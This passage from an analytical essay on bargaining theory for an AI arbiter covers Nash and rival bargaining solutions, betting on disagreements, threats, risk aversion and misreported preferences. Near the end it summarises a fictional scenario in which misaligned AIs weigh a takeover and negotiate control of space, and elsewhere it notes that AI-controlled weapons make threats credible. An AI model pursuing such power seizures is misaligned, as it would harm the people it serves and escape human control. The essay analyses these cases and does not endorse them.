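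One remedy would be to set a minimum weight for each party. Suppose A and B disagree as sharply as Alice and Bob, but divide a resource and have logarithmic utility, so that each gets a share equal to its weight. After one observation, the party that predicted badly gets 10%. A minimum of 20% would double that share and still leave each party with about 90% of the gain it had expected over an even split. The minimum reduces the expected gain more when the parties are more confident. If each is almost certain that the evidence will prove it right, a minimum of 20% takes away about a third of the expected gain.

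*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) makes a parallel argument about finance. It describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits are desirable because traders' beliefs differ.

The shifting rule, like a fixed weighted sum, can leave a party worse off than under its fallback. Critch lists this among the problems still to solve.

Disagreement about facts can even mean that no fixed division beats both parties' fallbacks. In the earlier example, A and B could fight over a resource worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Suppose each now believes they would win with probability 0.7. Both then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no division of the resource can give both that much, because their fallbacks add up to 1.12. But if an arbiter could discover who would have won, perhaps through a simulated war that both sides trusted,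 it could award that side everything without a fight. Both would sign, because each would expect 0.7 instead of 0.56.

A trusted simulation is a lot to ask for, but Critch defends betting for similar reasons. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he argued that a plan that leaves possible gains unclaimed may needlessly give some party less than its fallback, and that party then walks away.

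### Hidden and false beliefs

Critch and Russell assume that the parties have common knowledge of each other's priors, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They also assume that neither party wants to change its mind after learning what the other thinks. Filan objected that, by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, people who began with the same prior cannot disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. Critch replied that people from different cultures do not begin with the same prior. He also doubted that real disagreements are ever common knowledge, because longer discussion usually uncovers a confusion or a missing piece of information. This doubt is a reasonable answer to Aumann's theorem, but it also counts against Critch's own, which assumes common knowledge too.

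Private evidence can also lead the parties to agree on something false. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. Both draw white. Asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even, each assumes that the other probably drew black and answers that odd is more likely, but the total is two. An observer who knows the setup can work this out from their answers, and so could the two people if they shared what they knew. An arbiter that simply adopted each party's belief would act on a mistake that neither party would have made with all the evidence.

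Critch suggests that one party could give up some weight in return for what the other knows. He told Filan that he would also like the institutions governing powerful AI systems to have mechanisms for sharing information, so that they start out equally informed. Rival militaries would be reluctant to share, because much of the evidence behind their forecasts is secret.

The parties might also lie about their beliefs. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS published in 2018 thought the shifting weights would discourage this, because a party gains influence by supplying a model that explains the observations well. The cake example shows that this incentive is not always enough. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to be 50% sure.

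- If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1. Alice has 83% and gets the whole cake.
- If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. Alice has 36%, just over a third, so the robot splits the cake.

By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than he would get from an even split. By pretending to be less sure than she is, Alice still gets 30 when the cake is red and now gets 20 when it is green. Bob could protect himself by refusing to fix the starting weights until both had declared their beliefs, since he would then see that equal weights were bad for him. A general remedy is harder to find, and Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs and values among the unsolved problems.

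### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even if both parties are honest, their agreement on an option may be a weak reason to choose it. Mongin, a philosopher and economist, calls it **spurious unanimity** when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their rich neighbor. One group hopes that a flood of goods and people will end a way of life it considers backward. Everyone else values that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat this consensus as a case for funding the bridge, because an outsider can endorse people's shared conclusion only on the strength of their reasons, and here the reasons contradict each other. He leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

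*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker case, a duel between two gentlemen. Each rates winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Both choose to fight because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. If they had similar beliefs, they would call off the duel.

The founders of an arbiter could make the same mistake when they choose its rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

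Founders might answer that they don't need an outsider's approval, since people can bet their own money. That is fair enough for Alice and Bob, but much less convincing for a government that bets its citizens' future on its own forecasts, particularly if most of those citizens have never heard of the bet.

Critch accepts much of this criticism. He told Filan that his result describes what Pareto optimality requires and is not a recommendation: "I don't think that's how you should do things." A party with inaccurate beliefs would lose a small bet at every step, and its priority would go "down and down". He sees a conflict between cooperation, which betting encourages, and fairness to those who were mistaken when they signed. He thought that if the work did harm, it would most likely be because someone implemented the formula and people unwittingly signed up to a deal that looked excellent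 under their own false beliefs.

Filan defended the principle by noting that stock markets also reward the better informed and seem stable. People who know little about companies can still buy an index fund. Critch responded that markets have provoked revolts and that they give large amounts of resources to whoever predicts best.

An arbiter could let Bob adopt Alice's forecast as his official prior. The two would then always assign the same probabilities, so his weight would never change, and equal weights would give him half the cake. But the arbiter would then use Alice's beliefs to judge what was good for Bob.

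### Limiting the bets

Founders could screen out the most doubtful bets with a test from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013). A deal passes only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief that would make them all prefer it if they all held it. The cake bet fails because, compared with an even split, Alice gains only if red has a probability above 2/3, and Bob gains only if green does. Whatever probability they shared, their expected utilities from the bet would add up to 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake.

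The result depends on what the deal replaces. In the invented example of the simulated war, the bet passes the test when the alternative is a real fight, because both sides avoid the destruction whichever is stronger. It fails when the alternative is an even division. The founders could therefore allow the bets they need to avoid a war and reject those that only exploit a disagreement. The test requires the parties' utilities but not their actual beliefs, so nobody can gain by misreporting a forecast.

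A more drastic solution is to give the arbiter one set of beliefs about the world. Mongin describes an earlier impossibility theorem that applies to an arbiter with one set of probabilities and one utility function that must respect every unanimous preference. When the parties' beliefs differ, either the arbiter has to copy some party's probabilities or values, or the requirements contradict each other. Critch's arbiter avoids this problem because it keeps each party's beliefs attached to that party's values. Relaxing the standard of rationality doesn't remove the problem, according to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the impossibility to a much wider class of preferences.

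Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the theorem by requiring the arbiter to respect unanimity only where the parties agree about the relevant probabilities. The arbiter must then use a weighted average of their beliefs and a separate weighted average of their utilities. With equal weights, the robot would think red and green equally likely and would split the cake. This arbiter could still learn from evidence and come to share the better forecaster's view of the facts, but that party would gain no extra say over values. Alice and Bob would each give up the 7 points they had expected to gain from the bet. This looks like the safer bargain for rival states, provided that each still prefers it to its fallback.

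Sharing information until the parties hold the same beliefs may not fully solve the problem if those beliefs are vague. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of some event lies anywhere between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain from the reform at some probabilities in that range. If society had to withhold any judgment that both of them withhold, it could not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura would apply such a rule only where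 the parties' values do not conflict.

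## What would the Nash bargaining solution and its rivals prescribe?

Founders who agree on all the facts still have to pick one of the many deals that would leave both sides better off than fighting. A **bargaining solution** is a rule that picks a single outcome from the feasible set, given the fallbacks. Economists have proposed many such rules, and Nash's is the best known.

### Nash's axioms

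Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain with equal skill. He did not model their haggling. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, and then worked out which outcome meets them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions as four axioms:

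- **Pareto optimality.** The parties leave no gains unclaimed.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose a deal from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they turned down.

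Only one rule satisfies all four. It chooses the feasible outcome that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is a party's utility from the deal and d is its fallback, and neither party may get less than its fallback.

The proof starts with the outcome that has the highest product of gains, with units chosen so that each party's gain there equals 1. No feasible pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a pair, and the original outcome otherwise, would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains also never add up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the parties would choose a gain of 1 each from the larger set. That outcome is also in the feasible set, so by the last axiom they choose it there too.

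In the running example, A and B have fallbacks of 0.48 and 0.32. If A gets x, the product of their gains is (x − 0.48) × (0.68 − x). It is zero at both ends of the range of acceptable deals and highest in the middle, at x = 0.58. A therefore gets 0.58, B gets 0.42, and each gains 0.10.

If B reports its utilities from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its gain and the product both become ten times as large at every division, so the product still peaks at 0.58. The same change would multiply B's influence over a weighted sum by ten.

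### Weights as a result of the bargain

Every Pareto optimal deal maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' gains, and the weights are easy to find for Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of those gains. If a tiny move along the frontier reduces A's gain by a and increases B's by b, the product changes by (A's gain × b) − (B's gain × a), which must be zero at the maximum. The same move leaves the weighted sum unchanged if each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. These are the **implied weights**, and the founders calculate them after the bargain instead of arguing over them beforehand.

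Nash's own example illustrates the implied weights. Bill and Jack have nine goods between them and no money. At Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the weights are 1/12 and 1/5, or 5 to 12. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing an unweighted sum would leave it with Bill. With weights of 5 and 12, it counts for 10 if Bill keeps it and 12 if Jack gets it, so it goes to Jack. Maximizing the weighted sum gives the same allocation as Nash's solution for all nine goods.

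Nash's solution also selects a weight in Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists, where both sides came out ahead only if the welfarists' weight fell between 0.50 and about 0.59. It gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63, which implies a weight of 0.55 for the welfarists.

For A and B, though, the implied weights don't determine a division. Both gain 0.10, so their weights are equal and every division gives the same weighted sum. An arbiter given only the weights could hand the whole resource to either side. It would also need to be given the agreed division, or else to maximize the Nash product instead of the weighted sum.

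### Weights or the product?

If the founders could foresee everything that might happen and agreed on the probabilities, it would hardly matter whether they had the arbiter maximize the Nash product or a weighted sum with the implied weights. The plan that maximizes the product also maximizes that sum, so the arbiter would do the same things except when plans tie.

The objectives lead to different allocations when something unforeseen happens. Suppose a new technology lets A get 2 units of utility from each unit of the resource instead of 1. An arbiter with fixed, equal weights would now give A everything. An arbiter that maximizes the product, with the fallbacks still at 0.48 and 0.32, would give A 46% of the resource and B 54%. Both would benefit, with A's utility rising from 0.58 to 0.92 and B's from 0.42 to 0.54.

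A might reply that the technology would also have doubled the value of winning a fight. If the arbiter raised A's fallback to 0.96 to reflect this, it would again divide the resource 58 to 42. So founders who choose the product also have to say whether the arbiter should update the fallbacks.

One weakness of the product, discussed by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, is that the result depends on whether the parties bargain over all their decisions together or one at a time. Suppose an island is worth 9 to A and 1 to B, a strait is worth 1 to A and 9 to B, and each party's fallback is worth 0. If the arbiter maximizes the product separately for each dispute, it splits both the island and the strait in half, and each party gets a total of 5. If it treats them as one dispute, A gets the island, B gets the strait, and each party gets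 9. An arbiter with fixed, equal weights would give this second allocation even if the disputes came up years apart.

A product-maximizing arbiter must also commit to its plans. If A and B both want one indivisible prize and have fallbacks of 0, giving it to A scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The arbiter therefore tosses a coin. But if it recalculated after A won, handing over the prize would again score 0, so it would toss again.

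On balance, the implied weights suit a stream of disputes like those the founders had in mind, while the Nash product protects better against large surprises. A compromise would be to use the weights day to day and recalculate them from the product after a major change, though the founders would have to define what counts as one.

### Three rival solutions

Kıbrıs compares the main solutions using a negotiation over European Union membership. The EU and a candidate country must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods. The EU wants a low tariff and the candidate wants a high one. Both get a utility of 0 if the talks fail. Kıbrıs works through four pairs of utility functions. Combining two of them, so that the EU gets 2 × (1 − t) and the candidate gets √t, produces a case where every solution gives a different tariff.

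| Solution | Tariff | EU's gain | Candidate's gain | Nash axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.58 | None |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.62 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Scale invariance |
| Asymmetric Nash, with powers of 0.6 for the EU and 0.4 for the candidate | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Symmetry |
| Unweighted sum | 0.06 | 1.88 | 0.25 | Scale invariance |

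Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's axioms and obtained a different unique solution. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. The EU could gain at most 2 and the candidate at most 1, and the solution is a tariff of 0.38, which gives each 62% of its maximum gain.

Their replacement axiom is that new options should not hurt a party if they leave the other party's best case unchanged. Nash's solution can break this rule. Suppose A and B have fallbacks of 0, either could get 1 if the other got nothing, and the best joint option gives each of them 0.75. Both solutions choose the joint option. A discovery then adds an option that gives A 1 and B 0.70. Nash's solution switches to it because 1 × 0.70 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. B drops from 0.75 to 0.70, even though the discovery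 expanded what the two could achieve. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead uses a lottery to give each party 0.77.

The **egalitarian solution**, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both parties the same gain in utility. It protects them from new options more fully, since neither can lose when the feasible set expands. But it needs a common utility scale. Changing the EU's utility from 2 × (1 − t) to 1 − t would leave its preferences unchanged but lower the egalitarian tariff from 0.61 to 0.38. Founders who choose this solution would therefore have to argue about normalization again. The solution can also waste gains. If A could never gain more than 0.3, the basic version would limit B to 0.3 as well, even if B could gain more without reducing A's gain.

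The **asymmetric Nash solution** drops the assumption of equal bargaining skill. It raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying, and the powers add up to 1. With powers of 0.6 and 0.4, A gets its fallback of 0.48 plus 60% of the surplus of 0.20, for a total of 0.60, and B gets 0.40. Using "60/40" as the powers is much safer than using it as the weights of a sum, which would leave B with nothing here. Each party's implied weight is its power divided by its gain.

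The choice of solution sometimes matters little. In the fight between A and B, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give 58 to 42, because both parties value the surplus in the same way. In Tomasik's example, the three solutions give the welfarists 60.8, 60.8 and 61.8 respectively. Founders in such cases should focus on the fallbacks, which account for 0.80 of the 1.00 that A and B divide. The choice of solution matters more when the parties' utility functions have different shapes, or when nobody knows how to compare their units.

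### What would patient bargainers agree to?

Axioms describe a reasonable deal, but the bargaining parties may care more about what they could get by holding out. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players dividing a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. They can alternate offers forever, but both lose by delaying.

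Suppose two players are splitting a pie, and each values a slice in the next round at 0.9 of the same slice now. Let s be the share that a proposer can keep. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets s one round later, which is worth 0.9 × s now. The current proposer has to offer that much, so 1 − s = 0.9 × s, and s is about 0.53. If the rounds are so short that a slice loses only 1% of its value by the next round, s falls to about 0.502, so the split is nearly equal and going first gives almost no advantage. The players agree on the first offer, since both can work out how further bargaining would end.

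A less patient player gets less. If A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, A's share approaches two-thirds as the rounds get shorter. Rubinstein found that if, instead of discounting the future, each player loses a fixed amount per round, and the first proposer loses less than the other player, the first proposer gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected these games to Nash's solution. In one version the players are impatient. In the other they don't mind waiting, but any refusal might cause the talks to collapse. As the impatience or the risk of collapse becomes very small, the outcome approaches a Nash solution.

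The connection is easiest to see when talks may collapse after each refusal, with probability p. A player then accepts any offer whose gain over the fallback is at least 1 − p times what it would gain as the next proposer, and each proposer offers only that minimum. When the right to propose passes from A to B, A's gain is therefore multiplied by 1 − p and B's is divided by 1 − p, so the product of their gains is the same under both proposals. As p approaches zero, the two proposals converge, and they can meet only at the agreement that maximizes this product, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

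According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), the risk that talks collapse leads to the ordinary Nash solution, while impatience leads to an asymmetric version in which a party with half the other's discount rate has twice the other's bargaining power.

The survey also shows that the deal depends on how a fight could start. If one could break out by accident while A and B talk, the fallbacks are 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B, and A gets 0.58. If a fight happens only when one side chooses it, it is an outside option, which affects the deal only if it is worth more to that side than continuing to bargain. Suppose A and B are equally patient and an endless stand-off is worth nothing to either. They would then split the resource equally, because A would not give up 0.50 for a fight worth 0.48. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7, fighting would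 be worth 0.56 to A, so A would get 0.56 and B would get 0.44.

So before founders can put each side's war prospects into Nash's formula, they have to decide whether the danger is an accidental war or a deliberate one, and the stronger side will emphasize accidents.

This support for Nash's solution also has limits. When three players take turns making offers and need everyone's consent, any division can be an equilibrium if they are patient enough. The models also assume that nobody can make a binding commitment to hold out. If A could commit to accepting no less than 0.65, B's best option would be to take 0.35. Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can make many such commitments. AI systems might be better at it, as DiGiovanni's model assumes.

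These models are also not meant to show what is fair. The survey lists "How would a reasonable arbiter settle a dispute?" among the questions on which its theory has little bearing. The founders can use the theory to work out which terms each side could hold out for. That is useful if the arbiter has to keep them from walking away, but they might still have good reasons to write different terms.

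### Do unchosen options matter?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to agree not to pursue some of the other deals, and that they would still choose the same deal afterward.

Critics answer that the lost options can affect what is fair. Suppose A and B have fallbacks of 0 and agree to split a resource equally. A new rule then prevents B from holding more than half. Nash's solution still splits the resource equally, although B gets the most it could have and A gets only half of its best case. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds and B one-third.

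This is not obviously fairer, since B loses a sixth of the resource because of a limit that did not rule out the original deal. It would also be dangerous among rivals, because A would gain by getting such a limit imposed before the talks began. On this point Nash's axiom seems better for an arbiter, even if it is hard to defend as a general principle of fairness.

### Who counts as a party?

Nash's solution treats each party as one bargainer, so the result depends on how people are grouped. Treutlein considers three players dividing a surplus of 1, where two of the players have exactly the same goal. Nash's solution counts that goal's gain twice in the product of gains, so the goal gets two-thirds of the surplus, compared with half under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

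Treutlein sees this as a point in Nash's favor, because three players with different goals would each get a third. Founders of an arbiter might see it as a reason to bring in allies as extra parties. If a government had three loyal companies admitted as separate parties, their shared goal would get four-fifths of the surplus against a single rival. The asymmetric solution could prevent this by fixing each bloc's total bargaining power, but the parties would then have to bargain over those powers.

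Grouping can also hurt parties that want their own separate shares. Three equal parties dividing a resource of 1 get a third each. If two merge and bargain as one, the merged party gets half, or a quarter for each member. Chae and Heidhues find in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining situations like this one, though it can be profitable in other settings. An alliance of states would therefore do better to send several delegations than one. How a group reaches its own decisions may also matter. *Group Bargaining* (Yoo and Sethi, 2024) models how this affects a country's power in treaty negotiations.

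With more than two parties, some may also prefer to leave and make a separate deal. If A, B and C could produce 1 together, Nash's solution with fallbacks of 0 would give each a third. A and B would then have 0.67 between them, less than the 0.8 they could produce without C. Treutlein notes that Nash's solution can be unstable in this way because the fallbacks reflect only what each party gets if there is no agreement at all, not what smaller groups could achieve.

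### Disagreement over which solution is fair

A party that loses under one solution can always find another with respectable axioms. Strategic models do not show which solution to use, because more than one solution has such a model. Hervé Moulin devised a game in which the players bid for the right to make the first proposal, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues question whether this auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense.

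Eric van Damme took a more direct approach and had the parties bargain over the solution itself. Each party names a solution. If the two solutions conflict, the parties rule out any option that gives either of them more than its own solution would, then apply both solutions to the options that remain, repeating this as often as necessary. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. This is probably the best argument for treating Nash's solution as the default, but it works only if the parties already accept van Damme's procedure.

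AI systems that bargain for their owners could run into the same disagreement. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose one of two actions. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1, which is the higher total. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, which is more equal. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Nash's solution is to toss a coin between the two outcomes where they match, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. Each answer follows from a principle, but players who follow different principles can both end up with nothing.

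Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents on four small games. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, including a repeated version of the game above, had several ways that favored different players. Some agents learned by anticipating how their opponent would learn. Others used a form of tit-for-tat in which they cooperated to maximize a chosen measure of joint welfare, either the total payoff or one that also penalized inequality, and punished an opponent that seemed to defect.

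The researchers then paired agents trained separately. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both used the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they used different ones. In one game, a tit-for-tat agent punished some of its opponent's moves as cheating, although the opponent was only following a different impartial standard. The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards exactly, so the problem wasn't ignorance of what the other wanted.

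These experiments used tiny games and basic agents, far from systems that could discuss their differences at length. But they suggest that, besides each building an AI designed to be fair, the sides would have to agree on a standard of fairness before their AIs began to bargain, or give the AIs a way to settle on one.

Stastny and colleagues tried the second approach by giving the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable standards and letting them switch when an opponent seemed to follow a different one. Cooperation improved a lot, and in the repeated version of the game above it failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But the flexible agents could be exploited. An agent willing to accept either the highest total or the more equal outcome would always end up with the more equal one when its opponent accepted nothing else. A founder that says it would accept any of the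 standard solutions should expect its rival to insist on the one that suits the rival best.

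## Do threats, risk tolerance and false reports of preferences buy a better deal?

Bargaining solutions take the parties' fallbacks and utility functions as given, but a founding state could manipulate both by changing how damaging a fight would be and by lying about what it wants. Either tactic may get it a larger share of whatever the arbiter divides.

### Choosing how bad a fight would be

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to rivals who can threaten each other. Each party first chooses a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, and the two threats together determine what each party would then get. Each party then makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats. Nash (1950), a RAND Corporation paper with the same title, had already set out two ways to reach a solution, from axioms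 and from a model of the negotiation.

Suppose A and B have linear utilities and split the surplus from a resource worth 1 equally. B's share is then half of (1 + B's fallback − A's fallback), where each side's fallback is what it expects to get from a war. B therefore gains from anything that lowers A's fallback more than its own. If B prepares to wreck ports and power stations in a war, and this lowers A's fallback from 0.48 to 0.38 and B's from 0.32 to 0.27, B's share of the deal still rises from 0.42 to 0.445.

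A can do the same. Suppose A's preparations would lower its own fallback by 0.04 and B's by 0.10.

| Who prepares to wreck | Fallbacks (A, B) | Nash division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| Only B | 0.38, 0.27 | 0.555, 0.445 |
| Only A | 0.44, 0.22 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| Both | 0.34, 0.17 | 0.585, 0.415 |

Each party does better by preparing for war, whatever the other does. When both prepare, they divide the resource almost exactly as they would have before, but if the talks fail, a war now leaves them a combined 0.51 instead of 0.80.

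Nash's model assumes that threats are binding. Once talks have failed, B would rather fight an ordinary war than a ruinous one, so A might not believe B's threat of a ruinous war if humans still controlled B's weapons. The threat would be easier to believe if B had handed its weapons to an AI with fixed instructions to carry it out.

### Does power have to count?

The political philosopher John Rawls denied that political justice can rest on giving to people "according to their threat advantage" (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He held that a fair agreement between free and equal persons has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, because accidents of history should not shape principles that will govern people from then on. An arbiter's founding terms would govern people in much the same way,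 so the objection applies to them with some force.

The usual reply is that powerful parties will not agree to terms that ignore their power. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, imagines a galactic republic that meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they normalize their utilities without regard to what each controls, a sizable part of the galaxy's production will go to satisfying the slug, so the republic will refuse the deal.

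This reply does not show that A must get 0.58. A will sign anything that gives it more than 0.48, including an equal division, so its strength only sets a minimum. The reply gives even less support to B's extra 0.025, which B gets only because it found a new way to do damage. Rawls would exclude old advantages as well as new threats. Founders who can't do both could still accept the power each side already has and refuse to reward threats created for the talks, if they can tell the two apart.

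### The price of caution

A party can also lose ground just by disliking risk. Suppose A's utility is still linear but B's is the square root of its share. War gives B a 40% chance of 0.8, which is worth 0.4 × √0.8, or about 0.358. A certain share of only 0.128 is worth the same to B, so B would now give up a great deal to avoid the fight. The Nash product,

(A's share − 0.48) × (√(B's share) − 0.358),

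is highest when B gets about 0.305, down from 0.42. B ends up with less than the 0.32 it would win on average by fighting.

A has nearly 70% of the resource, but B's implied weight is larger, at about 0.525. Anyone who read only the weights in the treaty would think B had come out slightly ahead.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent, provided that they are bargaining over riskless outcomes. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which both players choose how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. Two identical players split the pie equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

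Caution on both sides makes a deal easier to reach. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China each think they have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Both are risk-averse about their share of future resources, so each would prefer some form of sharing to the gamble. If both had square-root utilities and the winner took everything, each would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter. That leaves a wide range of possible deals, and the less cautious side will push for a larger share.

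The disadvantage can reverse when the deal itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a player worse off than having no agreement. They found that Nash's solution can then favor the more risk-averse player, which needs better terms before it will sign.

An arbiter that might malfunction is a deal of this kind. Suppose A and B are each guaranteed 0.40 under the status quo, A is risk-neutral, and B has square-root utility. If the arbiter is sure to work, B gets 0.497, slightly less than half. If there is a 10% chance that the arbiter fails and leaves both with nothing, B's share rises to 0.524, because at 0.497 B would gain almost nothing over the status quo. A risk-neutral B would get 0.50 in both cases. So a cautious government should bring up the chance that the arbiter fails,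 while one that tolerates risk should present the arbiter as reliable and war as the risky option.

The economist Martin Osborne found another exception in a model where each side waits for the other to give in. In that model, a player's greater risk aversion can hurt its opponent, and a player may want to seem more cautious than it is. The standard result is a good guide when the choice is between a safe deal and a dangerous fight, but founders can't rely on it in every case.

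### A settlement that favors the weaker side

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario in which a party's caution reduces its share. Three AIs divide the universe and build Consensus-1 to enforce the division. Elara-3 acts for the United States and its allies. The other two, Deep-2 and Agent-4, are misaligned and would probably lose an all-out conflict. Yet Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, which leaves 25% for Elara-3.

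The scenario's explanation is that conflict is much worse for Elara-3, which cares about the people who would die and, like the humans it represents, prefers a small, certain share to the risk of losing everything. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect the United States to outcompete them if they merely survive, and they value whole galaxies enough to risk annihilation. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

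Ordinary risk aversion alone would not produce these numbers. Elsewhere in the scenario, the misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. If Elara-3 had a 90% chance of winning all of space, and its utility were the square root of its share, a guaranteed quarter would be worth 0.5 to it and the fight 0.9, so it would fight. To accept a quarter, it would have to value that quarter at least nine-tenths as much as the whole, or regard the war itself as a terrible loss.

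Both may be true here. The other AIs leave Earth to Elara-3, so Elara-3 keeps most of what living people care about, and a war would kill many of those people. The settlement is therefore closer to Nash's model of threats than to the square-root example. The weaker side gets a better deal because it can make conflict far worse for its opponent than for itself. The scenario's numbers are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Uncomfortably, an AI that cares about human lives has more to lose from a fight than one that does not.

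### False reports of preferences

B has a reason to hide its caution, which lowers its share. If B has square-root utility but claims that its utility is linear, its calculated share rises from 0.305 to 0.42. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two parties use Nash's solution to divide a single resource, and neither can claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other reports.

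Lies about a single resource change how it is divided but waste nothing. In 1981, Joel Sobel extended the analysis to bundles of several goods, where a party can also lie about which goods it wants. In the earlier example, an island is worth 9 to A and 1 to B, and a strait is worth 1 to A and 9 to B. If both parties are honest, each gets 9. If A claims to want the strait twice as much as the island, Nash's solution gives A the island and a quarter of the strait. A's true total rises by 0.25 to 9.25, while B's falls to 6.75, so the two together lose 2 units of value.

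A party can also exaggerate its fallback. Under the formula for linear utilities, B gains 0.01 for every 0.02 it adds to its claimed fallback, and A has the same incentive. But if A claims 0.60 and B claims 0.44, the claims together exceed the whole resource, and no deal seems possible.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure removes this problem completely. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them, when it is uncertain which of them values it more. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would benefit.

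Their result applies directly to a division. Suppose each party's fallback is equally likely to be any value from 0.40 to 0.60, and only that party knows it. A deal would benefit both whenever the fallbacks add up to less than 1. Under the best possible procedure, the parties sign only if the fallbacks add up to 0.95 or less. They miss about 44% of the deals that would have helped both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture 84% of the possible gains.

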